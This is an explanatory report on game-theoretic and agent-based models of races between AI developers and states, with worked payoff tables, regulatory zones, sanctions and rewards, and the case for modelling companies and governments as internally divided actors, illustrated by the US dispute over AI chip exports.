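# Agent-based simulations of AI races with internally divided developers and states

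## What these simulations are and what dividing the actors is meant to add

An AI race is a contest in which companies or governments try to be first to build a very capable AI system, and each can gain time by doing less safety work. Researchers can study such a race with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many separate decision-makers follow rules and their interaction produces the overall outcome. Here the decision-makers are developers or states, which repeatedly choose between fast, risky work and slower, safer work. Nearly every such model treats each company or state as a single decision-maker. Real companies have boards, safety teams and sales departments, and real states have legislatures and presidents. Dividing the actors is meant to show whether including some of these internal decision-makers changes the outcome.

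### Why a developer might cut safety work, and why researchers model it

Safety work requires money and, above all, time. If most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, a developer that tests carefully may lose to one that does not. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes companies and nations that fear missing out and may skip ethical and safety checks to reach the market before their rivals.

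Stuart Armstrong and colleagues gave an early mathematical version in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. Each firm has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to keep. The firm with the highest score wins, and precautions lower the score. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its own safety level. Any one firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. How strong the pull is depends on how much a firm minds losing. Averaged over capabilities, each of n firms wins with probability 1/n, and its expected payoff is

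(1/n) × S + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − e) × S,

where S is the expected level of safety and e measures how bad it is to see someone else win. If e is 0, a loser does as well as the winner and the payoff is simply S, so nobody has a reason to race. If e is 1, losers get nothing.

Some politicians talk as if e were close to 1. Senator Tim Scott said "Losing this race is not an option" when he opened a hearing on chip exports on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

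The real AI race is a single case, still under way, so nobody can compare how it goes with and without a regulation. *To regulate or not* (2019), in which The Anh Han and colleagues set out what is now the most widely used AI race game, gives the shortage of data as its reason for building a model. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, adds the practical reason that a government needs some idea of how the competition works, and how its own choices would alter it, before choosing between strict rules and none. These are fair reasons, but a modeller needs the same missing data to set the model's parameters, and Han (2023) acknowledges that data on the risks and gains of cutting corners usually do not exist early in a technology's life.

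### Three ways to analyse the same contest

Imagine two pizza shops competing for a year's contract, worth £1,000, to feed an office block. Each owner can tell the drivers to keep to the speed limit or to speed. If both owners choose the same policy, they split the contract. If only one shop speeds, it takes the whole sum. A speeding shop may have an accident, however, and an accident wipes out whatever that shop has won. One shop's expected earnings look like this:

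| Rival's policy | Own policy | Accident chance 30% | Accident chance 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | £500 | £500 |
| Careful | Speeding | £700 | £400 |
| Speeding | Careful | £0 | £0 |
| Speeding | Speeding | £350 | £200 |

**Solving the game for its equilibrium** means looking for a pair of choices that neither owner would want to change alone. With a 30% chance of an accident, there is one such pair. Each shop can expect to earn more by speeding whatever its rival does, so both speed and expect £350 each, although each would have had £500 if both had driven carefully. With a 60% chance, there are two such pairs, both careful or both speeding, because each shop can expect to earn more by matching its rival. The calculation doesn't determine which of the two the shops will reach. Armstrong and colleagues' race is a game of this type, played once, and its solution assumes that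 every firm works out its best choice.

**An evolutionary game model** adds change over time. In a pizza-shop version, hundreds of shops are paired at random to compete for contracts. The owners do no calculations. Occasionally one of them looks at what another shop earned and copies its policy if it earned more, so policies that earn more spread. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the field in 1973 with a study of animal contests, and its terms come from biology. Payoff is called fitness, and a policy's fitness depends on how common the other policies are. Let x be the share of shops that speed. When the accident chance is 60%, a speeding shop earns 400 − 200x pounds on average and a careful one earns 500 − 500x, so speeding earns more once x passes one third. Which of the two possible outcomes the population reaches therefore depends on where it starts, because speeding takes over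 if x begins above one third and dies out if it begins below.

In a small population, a worse strategy can also spread by chance. Han (2023) accounts for this in a population of 100 development teams by calculating how likely each strategy is to invade a population that uses another. Those probabilities give the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

**An agent-based model** represents each shop separately. One owner copies only the shops on the same street, another has been careful since an accident three years ago, and a third has a loan to repay and cannot afford a bad month. The computer simulates the year week by week, many times with different random events, and the modeller counts how often each outcome occurs. One district may fill up with speeding shops while the next stays careful, a difference that a citywide average would hide. This kind of model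 requires more assumptions, and any of them might be responsible for the result.

Evolutionary and agent-based models overlap in practice. Han (2022) uses both, and turns to simulation when the equations become too hard to solve, for example when players interact only with their neighbours in a complicated network. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) studies an AI race on this kind of network. Players still copy each other by an evolutionary rule, but the network determines whom each player can copy.

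### One mind per company, and three ways to drop the assumption

Each pizza shop so far has had one owner with one opinion. Social scientists call such a player a unitary actor, meaning a company or state that the modeller represents as a single decision-maker with one set of goals and beliefs. The assumption is easy to miss because people make it all the time in ordinary speech ("China wants", "Google decided"). Han (2023) counts both AI companies and nations as "development teams" in his simulations, so the same kind of agent can represent a start-up or a country of a billion people.

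Political scientists have argued for half a century about whether to treat a state as a single actor. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison explained the Cuban Missile Crisis in three ways. In the first, each government weighs its options and picks the best one, as a sensible person would. In the second, government actions are produced by organisations, whose existing plans limit what leaders can order and whose routines limit how those orders are carried out. In the third, government actions result from bargaining among senior officials with different incentives.

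Roberts (2025), in *Simulating Three Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models with 13 Days*, turned these accounts into three sets of rules for one board game about the crisis. Under the official rules, each superpower is a single player choosing between cards. In the organisational version, one group of students narrows the choice to two cards, a second group settles how each card would work, and the student playing President Kennedy then picks one. The bargaining version gives the Navy, the Air Force and other departments private lists of cards that earn points for that department alone, so their players lobby the president to choose those cards. Students in the organisational version often found that the president was unhappy with the options and that the planners were annoyed at what the president did with them. Roberts used a survey and a quiz to find out how well the games taught the theory,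 so the results don't show whether a divided government behaves differently from a united one. The game is still a good illustration of the modeller's task, which is to change how one player makes decisions internally while keeping the board and the cards the same.

There are three obvious ways to make that change for AI races, and each produces what this report calls a divided actor.

The first way to divide an actor is to give the company or state factions that disagree. The people in charge may disagree about whether the risk is serious or overblown, or they may agree about the risk but differ on how much it matters. The modeller then needs an internal decision rule, which turns the factions' wishes into one action. This rule might be a majority vote, an average, a veto or the leader's choice.

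Another way to divide an actor is to give it sub-units that compete for resources. A safety team and a product team may both want a safe product and still need the same computing power this month. Safety work can then shrink because the product team got the budget, even if the two teams never disagreed about safety.

The third is to replace the leader partway through, so that the company has a single decision-maker at any moment but not the same one for the whole race. OpenAI came close to such a change in November 2023, when its board dismissed its chief executive, who returned a few days later.

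### A divided state: the American dispute over AI chips

American policy on selling AI chips to China is a clear current example of disagreement inside one player. The administration grants or refuses export licences, while Congress can write limits into law, and the two have favoured different policies. A race model would probably treat that policy as one move by one actor.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing case-by-case licences (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Many members of Congress wanted tighter limits. One proposal for such limits, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against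 it with White House backing (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

During 2026 the lawmakers who wanted tighter limits pushed to attach three other bills to the next annual defence package. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. On 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to join the package, Faisal reports. The same day his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled into China. Trump had publicly supported Huang. The committee still authorised a subpoena for Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he failed to appear on 17 December, according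 to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

The split does not follow party lines. Scott is a Republican, and so is Jim Banks, the AI Overwatch Act's main sponsor in the Senate. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backs all three bills. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in November that a consensus for limits was growing (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

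A modeller with a single American player would have to treat all this as the United States changing its mind, from preferring looser sales in 2025 to being close to a ban a year later. If Congress and the White House are modelled separately, the same reversal could come from a shift in which of them prevails, even if neither had changed its preferences. This is only a possible explanation, since some legislators may well have changed their minds. The three bills were also not yet law in early December, and the record of White House resistance is clearer for the GAIN AI Act than for them. The example is also limited because deciding whether to slow a rival through chip controls is different from deciding how carefully to develop one's own AI.

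### What a divided model has to prove

Adding people to a model can easily teach us nothing new. In the pizza shop example, suppose an owner puts the chance of an accident at 60%, while the delivery manager, who earns a bonus for speed and does not pay for crashes, acts as if the chance were zero. If the shop follows the average of the two, it speeds, exactly as it would with a single owner who puts the chance at 30%. Including the manager explains where the 30% comes from, but the unitary model would give the same answer with that one number changed.

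If the owner can veto speeding instead, the shop stays careful as long as its rival does, even though the people and their opinions are the same as before. A researcher who tried only the averaging rule might conclude that internal disagreement makes shops reckless, when the averaging caused the recklessness.

The two questions to ask of any divided model are what it shows that a unitary one could not, and whether it would still show this if the modeller had built it differently.

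A single decision-maker with a complicated enough rule can imitate much of what a divided actor does. From outside, a shop where the manager takes over after every bad month looks like a shop with one owner who speeds up work after a bad month. Dividing the actor is worth the extra complexity if the parts correspond to something an observer can check, such as who controls the budget or how many votes each side has on the board. It also helps if somebody could act on one part alone. For example, a regulator considering whether to give safety teams a legal right to delay a release would learn little from a model that doesn't include a safety team.

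### How much direct work exists

Searches for AI race models with internally divided actors have found many models with unitary actors, but no published one in which factions inside a developer make its safety choice. Another search of preprints in December 2026 returned six papers, all of which appear to use one decision-maker per company or state.

They include *To regulate or not*, the study of races on networks and the windfall clause paper. The newer ones change who or what makes the decisions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants play the developers. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), large language models play them, each acting for a whole company in races of two to five players.

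*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between the United States and China. Its basic version assumes that safety research progresses at the same rate for every player. A proposed extension lets each player choose how much to invest in that research, so the two sides can face different risks. Race models fairly often include such differences between players, but representing disagreement within Washington or Beijing would require another layer that this model does not have.

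The finding that no such model has been published is provisional. Six preprints are a small sample, and a search for "factions" could easily miss a journal article or government wargame that describes the same idea in other words.

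## Writing the rules of the race

Before splitting a developer into factions, a modeller needs a model of the race between developers. The usual choice is the AI race game from *To regulate or not*. Deriving its main results takes a few lines of algebra, and the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* builds on the game.

### The AI race game

Two developers compete to reach a dominant AI system, which is W steps away. In every round, each developer chooses Safe, which costs c and moves it one step forward, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it s steps forward, where s is larger than 1. The developers also sell products in a market worth b per round, which they divide in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers who finish together share it.

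A developer that plays Unsafe in every round faces a private risk p_r, the chance of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. If it plays Unsafe in half its rounds, it faces half that risk.

The payoffs below are for one round with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, and they exclude the prize and the setback.

| Own action | Rival's action | Payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
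| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | b/2 | 2 |

This simplified table comes from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). The original version adds a chance that an Unsafe developer gets caught and loses its sales for that round.

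A developer earns more by playing Unsafe, whatever its rival does. Two Unsafe developers also earn more than two Safe ones, because they split the same market without paying for precautions. Only the setback, which the table leaves out, gives developers a reason to be careful, so the results depend heavily on p_r.

The prize enters as an average per round. A Safe developer needs W rounds to finish and an Unsafe one needs only W/s, so winning alone is worth B/W per round to the first and sB/W to the second. With W = 100 and B = 10,000, that is 100 against 150. Adding the round payoffs and multiplying an Unsafe developer's total by its chance of avoiding a setback gives these averages for developers that never change their action:

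| Own action | Rival's action | p_r = 0.2 | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 121.9 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

### Where caution pays and where it spreads

When the prize is this large, the round payoffs barely matter and it is possible to ignore them. Two Safe developers then earn B/(2W) each. Two Unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W) each. Developers as a group do better with everyone Safe when

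B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether Safe behaviour will spread by imitation is a separate question, which game theorists assess for large populations with a test called risk dominance. They add up what each strategy earns against both kinds of rival, and the strategy with the higher total is more likely to take over from the other. It is also the strategy that earns more when the population is split evenly between the two.

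Safe earns B/(2W) against a Safe rival and no prize at all against an Unsafe one. Unsafe takes the whole prize from a Safe rival and half of it against an Unsafe one, which makes three halves. Safe therefore wins the test when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Both results match the thresholds in *To regulate or not*. Including the round payoffs, with the numbers above and no chance of detection, gives 0.34 and 0.78, so leaving them out changes the results very little.

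| Speed advantage s | All do better Safe above | Safe spreads above | Width of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

Between the two thresholds, developers would all earn more by being careful but end up rushing. This gap is 2/(3s) wide, so it is widest when cutting corners saves hardly any time. Even a small time saving matters because a developer who wins by a single round takes the entire prize. At s = 1.1, an Unsafe developer finishes after about 91 rounds instead of 100, and its careful rival gets nothing. At s = 3 the gap is narrower, but only because the lower threshold has risen, and the range in which everybody rushes and earns more by doing so has grown.

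The lower threshold exists because the game scores developers by earnings per round, so finishing in two thirds of the time makes the same prize worth one and a half times as much. If the modeller scored total earnings over the race instead, the speed advantage s would not matter. Developers would collectively do better playing Safe at any p_r above zero, and Safe would spread at any p_r above two thirds. The pizza shops competing for a contract were scored this way, which is why a 60% chance of an accident was not enough to favour careful driving. Scoring by the round makes sense if a developer that finishes early can go straight on to another race of the same kind. It is harder to defend if the prize is lasting dominance, which a developer can win only once.

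### What a regulator could take from the game

*To regulate or not* names the three ranges of risk. The innovation zone is below 1 − 1/s, where developers rush and earn more by doing so. At p_r = 0.2, a rule that forced everyone to be Safe would cut each developer's average from 61.6 to 51. The compliance zone is above 1 − 1/(3s), where Safe behaviour spreads without regulation. The dilemma zone is between the two. At p_r = 0.6, each developer would get 51 if all were Safe, but they end up with 30.8 because a lone Unsafe developer among Safe ones gets 61. The paper concludes that when the prize is near, only the dilemma zone calls for regulation.

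That advice rests on a narrow measure of welfare, because the game adds up only the developers' payoffs. In the model, a setback wipes out the gains of the firm that caused it but doesn't harm customers or bystanders. The innovation zone is where rushing benefits AI companies on average, and a government would need much more information before concluding that it benefits the country.

The game is more useful for judging which penalties would work. Neither large-prize threshold depends on the chance of detection, because a developer who is caught loses one round of sales but can still win the prize. Fines on today's products would do little to deter a developer pursuing a prize worth 10,000. Han and colleagues therefore studied penalties that act on speed. In their version, a careful developer can slow down an Unsafe rival by also slowing itself. If it is willing to stop both of them completely,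 Safe behaviour spreads throughout the dilemma zone. But sanctions can also suppress rushing in the innovation zone, where the developers would have gained from it. Rewards, which speed up careful rivals, avoided that problem in several of the cases they examined.

Retaliation inside the race doesn't work. The game includes a conditional strategy that starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move. In many repeated games a rule like this protects cooperation, because cheating brings one gain and then retaliation in every later round. In this game, a rival that cheats in the opening round takes a lead. The conditional developer matches the rival's speed from the second round on but never catches up, so it finishes just behind and wins no prize.

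Extra competitors make the dilemma zone larger. With N teams, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, while the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. When s = 1.5, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 with two teams to 0.94 with five. One Unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones, and a larger field is more likely to include an Unsafe team.

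Rushing can be stable even in the compliance zone. At p_r = 0.9, a developer facing an Unsafe rival earns 7.7 by rushing and 0.6 by switching to Safe, so when everyone is rushing, no developer gains by stopping alone. Everyone playing Safe is also stable, which gives two stable outcomes, as there were for the pizza shops with a 60% chance of an accident. The game predicts the Safe outcome because of its assumptions about how developers copy each other, which are a separate modelling choice.

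### When the finish line is far away

If W is very large, the prize per round shrinks to almost nothing and payoffs come almost entirely from the product market. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, developers as a group do better playing Safe when p_r is above 0.5, but always-Safe developers can displace always-Unsafe ones only when it is above 0.64. The conditional strategy does much better here than in the short race, because losing one round out of a million hardly matters. It spreads whenever p_r exceeds 0.25.

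Between 0.25 and 0.5, then, caution can spread even though developers would get higher payoffs by rushing. *To regulate or not* concludes that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. This conclusion needs care, partly because the paper's idea of welfare is narrow and partly because of how it assigns risk. A conditional developer that meets an Unsafe one plays Unsafe in every round but the first, yet the paper's payoff table gives it no risk of a setback. If both developers faced the same risk, the conditional strategy's threshold would move from 0.25 to 0.5, the point at which rushing stops giving higher payoffs, and this reversed dilemma would disappear.

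### Making the harm common to everyone

Under the rules described so far, only the developer who rushes suffers when things go wrong. Many people who worry about advanced AI fear a catastrophe that hits everyone, regardless of who built the system. Changing the rule to reflect this can alter a developer's incentives completely or hardly at all, depending on how much a catastrophe would take from those who had already lost the race.

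*To regulate or not* includes a mild version of the change, in which a Safe developer also loses some or all of its earnings when its Unsafe rival has a disaster. When the prize is large, both thresholds stay where they were, because the Safe developer had already lost the race and the disaster takes away only its 0.6 per round. In long races, where a loser has earnings to protect, sharing the harm makes Unsafe behaviour more common, because the Safe developer bears part of the harm from its rival's disaster and so gains less by being careful.

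This literature included a common catastrophe from the start. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave every team a payoff of zero if the winner's AI caused a disaster. The windfall clause paper summarises this model, in which n teams compete and e measures how much they mind losing. The temptation to cut safety also depends on μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting.

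Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Each extra win is worth the safety level times e. Against this, the team adds x to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

safety level = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at a 50% chance of disaster and five teams at 80%.

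The model's finding that more teams mean more danger has an exception that summaries often omit. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take risks, and in a large field the winner is unlikely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the paper's formulas give a 56% chance of disaster with two teams and 72% with five. With μ = 5, which makes skill count for much more, the chance falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In the model, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability are also always safer than teams that know their own or everyone's.

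In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also study the number of firms, using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms moves a larger share into speed and raises the risk of doom. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI (AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people) turns from positive to negative for the firm that gets there, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try to win.

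### Why a bigger disaster may deter nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* turns this reasoning into a formula. Two players decide when to deploy an AGI. Suppose that a working one is worth 30 to whoever deploys first, that deployment costs 10, that the system is safe with probability 0.8, and that an unsafe one does damage of 100 to each player it harms. The expected payoffs are:

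| Who suffers the damage | Deploying first | Rival deploys first |
|---|---|---|
| Only the player who deployed | −6 | 0 |
| Both players | −6 | −20 |

Deploying is a losing bet in both rows. When the harm is private, a player would rather let the rival deploy. When both suffer, the player who comes second faces the same 20% risk with no chance at the prize, so each tries to go first. Because the expected damage from shared harm is the same for going first or second, players start to prefer going first once the prize exceeds 12.5, whether the damage is 100 or 1,000. The prize needed to make deployment worthwhile in itself rises from 37.5 to 262.5 between those two damage levels. The range of prizes between the two thresholds, which the paper calls the "suicide region", therefore grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

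A player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even less reason to wait. If it puts its own chance of a safe system at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.7, going first seems to spare it an expected loss of 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. In this case a larger disaster speeds up the race, because the player that most fears a disaster sees the most to gain from deploying before a rival it considers careless.

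Two changes would restore restraint in the model. One is to make the first mover liable for an additional private loss, which does not cancel out. A penalty of 200, twice the damage to one player, would make it wait as long as a planner who counted the harm to both. The other is to share the prize. If the loser were guaranteed 40% of the prize, the first mover would wait just as long. The paper concedes that no company or state could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe, so liability is more realistic for disasters that people survive.

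The table has no column for the case where nobody deploys, which would give both players zero, a better result than anything else in the second row. The paper leaves this case out because it treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. The size of the disaster cancels out because of that assumption, and would matter again if a player believed that waiting would make the rival wait too.

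In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the labs' speed comes from wanting to win and how much from ignoring the harm to others. In the model, a catastrophe destroys every lab's stake, but each lab counts only its own part of the loss. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three racing labs cross this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research spending, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of this difference in risk. The result depends on which cause is removed first, so Gan also averages over both orders, which puts the contest's share at 65%. That average drops to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

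This would favour prize-sharing over liability, but the contest's large share follows partly from the model's assumptions. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, then sets the contest's strength at the level that would make them choose to do so. Any other reason for devoting so much to research, such as overconfidence or pressure from investors, would therefore appear in the model as desire for the prize. This step matters less for conclusions about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

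### When holding back makes everyone safer

Shared harm can also produce restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at every moment, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, which is below 1. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

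The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while the firms race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep up a safe pace together, and they race.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A worse hazard therefore encourages caution. In the suicide region it has the opposite effect, although the catastrophe hits everyone equally in both models.

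The two models differ in what a player achieves by holding back. In the suicide region, holding back doesn't reduce the danger because the rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, the leader's position determines the danger, so a leader that pauses makes both firms safer, and it can resume if the other firm doesn't reciprocate. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether AI development is more like one irreversible launch or a long series of releases that rivals can watch. Secrecy makes it more like a single launch. When firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone reacts, and in the middle range of hazards firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

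Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. C is the harm from that catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. If the states are equally capable and the contest is winner-takes-all with little technical uncertainty, each races even if the other pauses when C is below about 1.6, and each pauses even if the other races when C is above about 8.9. Between those values, each wants to do whatever the other does, so a pause depends on trust.

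If one state is well ahead, the two states can want different things. With a capability lead of 0.3 on the model's scale, the leader would pause at any positive C, since it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9. Reducing the winner's advantage helps in either situation. A 30% cut lowers the two thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 5.9.

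Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each nation as one rational actor, while real policy comes from many people playing their own strategic games. Their examples are America's two parties and four-year presidential terms. This simplification could matter when decision-makers within a country hold values of C on opposite sides of a threshold. Suppose a president puts C at 1 and the legislature puts it at 3. If the rival state offers to pause, the president would keep racing and the legislature would accept. The model needs a single value of C for the country and has no rule for choosing between the two.

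## Choosing how agents learn and whom they compete with

The rules of the race determine what each developer earns, but not how it reacts to its earnings. The modeller also has to choose how developers change strategy, such as by a copying rule, how many developers there are, and who competes with whom.

### How an evolutionary simulation runs

Han and colleagues follow the usual procedure in their work on rewards and sanctions:

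1. Create a population of Z developers, often 100, and give each a strategy, such as always Safe or always Unsafe.
2. Pair the developers at random for whole races and work out each one's average payoff.
3. Pick one developer at random and let it compare its payoff with another's. It may then copy the other's strategy.
4. Occasionally, let a developer switch to a random strategy instead. Biologists call this mutation.
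5. Repeat many times, and measure the share of time that the population spends with each strategy.

In step 3, suppose that developer B looks at developer A, and that their payoffs are f_B and f_A. B copies A with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(f_A − f_B))),

where β is the selection intensity, which sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. If A earned 1 more than B, the probability is 0.50 when β = 0.01 and 0.88 when β = 2. The rule also allows mistakes. At β = 2, a developer copies a rival that earned 1 less with probability 0.12.

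The effect of β depends on the size of the payoffs. Even a β of 0.01 can influence copying in the AI race game, because the prize is worth 100 per round. In a population split evenly between Safe and Unsafe at p_r = 0.6, Unsafe developers earn about 20 more on average, so the probability of copying them is 0.55 when β = 0.01 and practically 1 when β = 1.

Small advantages also add up over many comparisons. With β = 0.01, one Unsafe newcomer among 99 Safe developers has an 11% chance of eventually converting everyone, compared with 1% if developers copied each other at random. One Safe newcomer among 99 Unsafe developers has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of doing the same. The population therefore spends almost all its time Unsafe. Long-run shares can be calculated from takeover chances like these if mutation is so rare that each newcomer's strategy either dies out or takes over before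 the next newcomer appears.

### Rewards and sanctions between developers

The same method can show what happens when Safe developers give up some of their own speed to slow down Unsafe rivals (a sanction) or help Safe ones (a reward). In practice, a sanction might mean reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, and a reward might mean sharing staff or knowledge.

A sanction can work even if it hurts both sides equally. Suppose the sanctioner brings both developers to a halt. Nobody wins the prize, so the sanctioner loses 1 per round on precautions and the Unsafe developer gets nothing. At p_r = 0.6, a sanctioner's payoffs against its own kind and against an Unsafe rival add up to 51 − 1 = 50. The corresponding total for an Unsafe developer is 30.8 + 0 = 30.8, so the sanctioning strategy is more likely to spread.

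Sanctioners don't stay dominant permanently, however. Once no Unsafe developers remain, sanctioners earn the same as Safe developers that never punish anyone, so these non-punishers can replace them by chance. Unsafe newcomers can then spread again. The long-run share of Unsafe behaviour falls, but the population keeps cycling.

Rewards have a similar weakness. They lower the risk above which Safe behaviour can displace Unsafe from 1 − 1/(3s) to

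1 − (1 + speed given − speed given up)/(3s).

If s = 1.5 and a rewarder gives up 1.5 steps per round to give its rival 3, this threshold drops from 0.78 to 0.44. But a developer that accepts help without returning it wins the race alone and earns about 400 per round, while two rewarders who help each other earn about 126 each. Rewarders therefore remain rare, but they are still useful because they displace Unsafe developers before ordinary Safe developers displace the rewarders. With these numbers and a risk of 0.75, rewards left less Unsafe behaviour than sanctions of the same size, but sanctions did at least as well in most other cases in the dilemma zone.

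**Blanket punishment lowers welfare when the risk is low and punishing barely slows the punisher.** At p_r = 0.2, two Unsafe developers earn 61.6 each and two Safe ones earn 51. Suppose a sanctioner can cut an Unsafe rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 while its own falls only from 1 to 0.9. The sanctioner then wins the race and earns about 92 per round, while its rival earns about 1.4. Sanctioners can therefore take over a population that was better off when everyone rushed, at least by the game's narrow measure of welfare.

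Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that strong sanctions suit technologies known to be very risky, such as new aircraft. Han also describes a scheme in which developers can voluntarily commit to safety and only those who break the commitment face sanctions. In his group's simulations, this reduced Unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone without suppressing it where rushing benefited everyone. A government would still need to make the commitment attractive, since a developer that expects to cut corners can decline to make it.

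### Uneven networks and the developers at their centre

So far, any developer could meet any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, each developer races against its network neighbours and copies only them. Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues compared four structures:

- a well-mixed population of 100, in which everyone is linked to everyone
- a square grid of 1,024 developers, each with four neighbours
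- two kinds of scale-free network with 1,000 developers, in which most have a few links and a few hubs have very many. One kind also contains many triangles, where a developer's neighbours are neighbours of each other.

The grid gave almost the same results as the well-mixed population, and so did a version with eight neighbours. The scale-free networks produced more Safe behaviour across much of the dilemma zone, especially those with many triangles. The increase was largest near the top of the zone, at risks such as 0.65 and 0.78, and small near the bottom. In very long races, hubs tended to play Unsafe, sometimes even when developers would have earned more if they had all played Safe.

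A hub can spread caution to its neighbours and then to other hubs. A developer's score is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. Suppose p_r = 0.6 and a hub has 20 neighbours, half of them Safe. The hub scores 516 if it is Safe and 918 if it is Unsafe. A neighbour with only two links can score at most 122, so it will tend to copy the hub in either case. As its neighbours copy it, a Safe hub's score rises to 1,020, while an Unsafe hub's falls to 616. Safe hubs then outscore Unsafe hubs, and the Unsafe hubs start to copy them.

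This mechanism depends on adding up each developer's payoffs across its links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's score by its number of links, the results looked much like those for the grid. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* reports a related weakness in simpler games, where uneven networks help cooperation when participation costs are low but lose their advantage when those costs are high. Adding up payoffs makes sense for a company that sells in 20 separate markets, but much less for a race to AI supremacy, because it lets a hub with 20 links win the supremacy prize 20 times.

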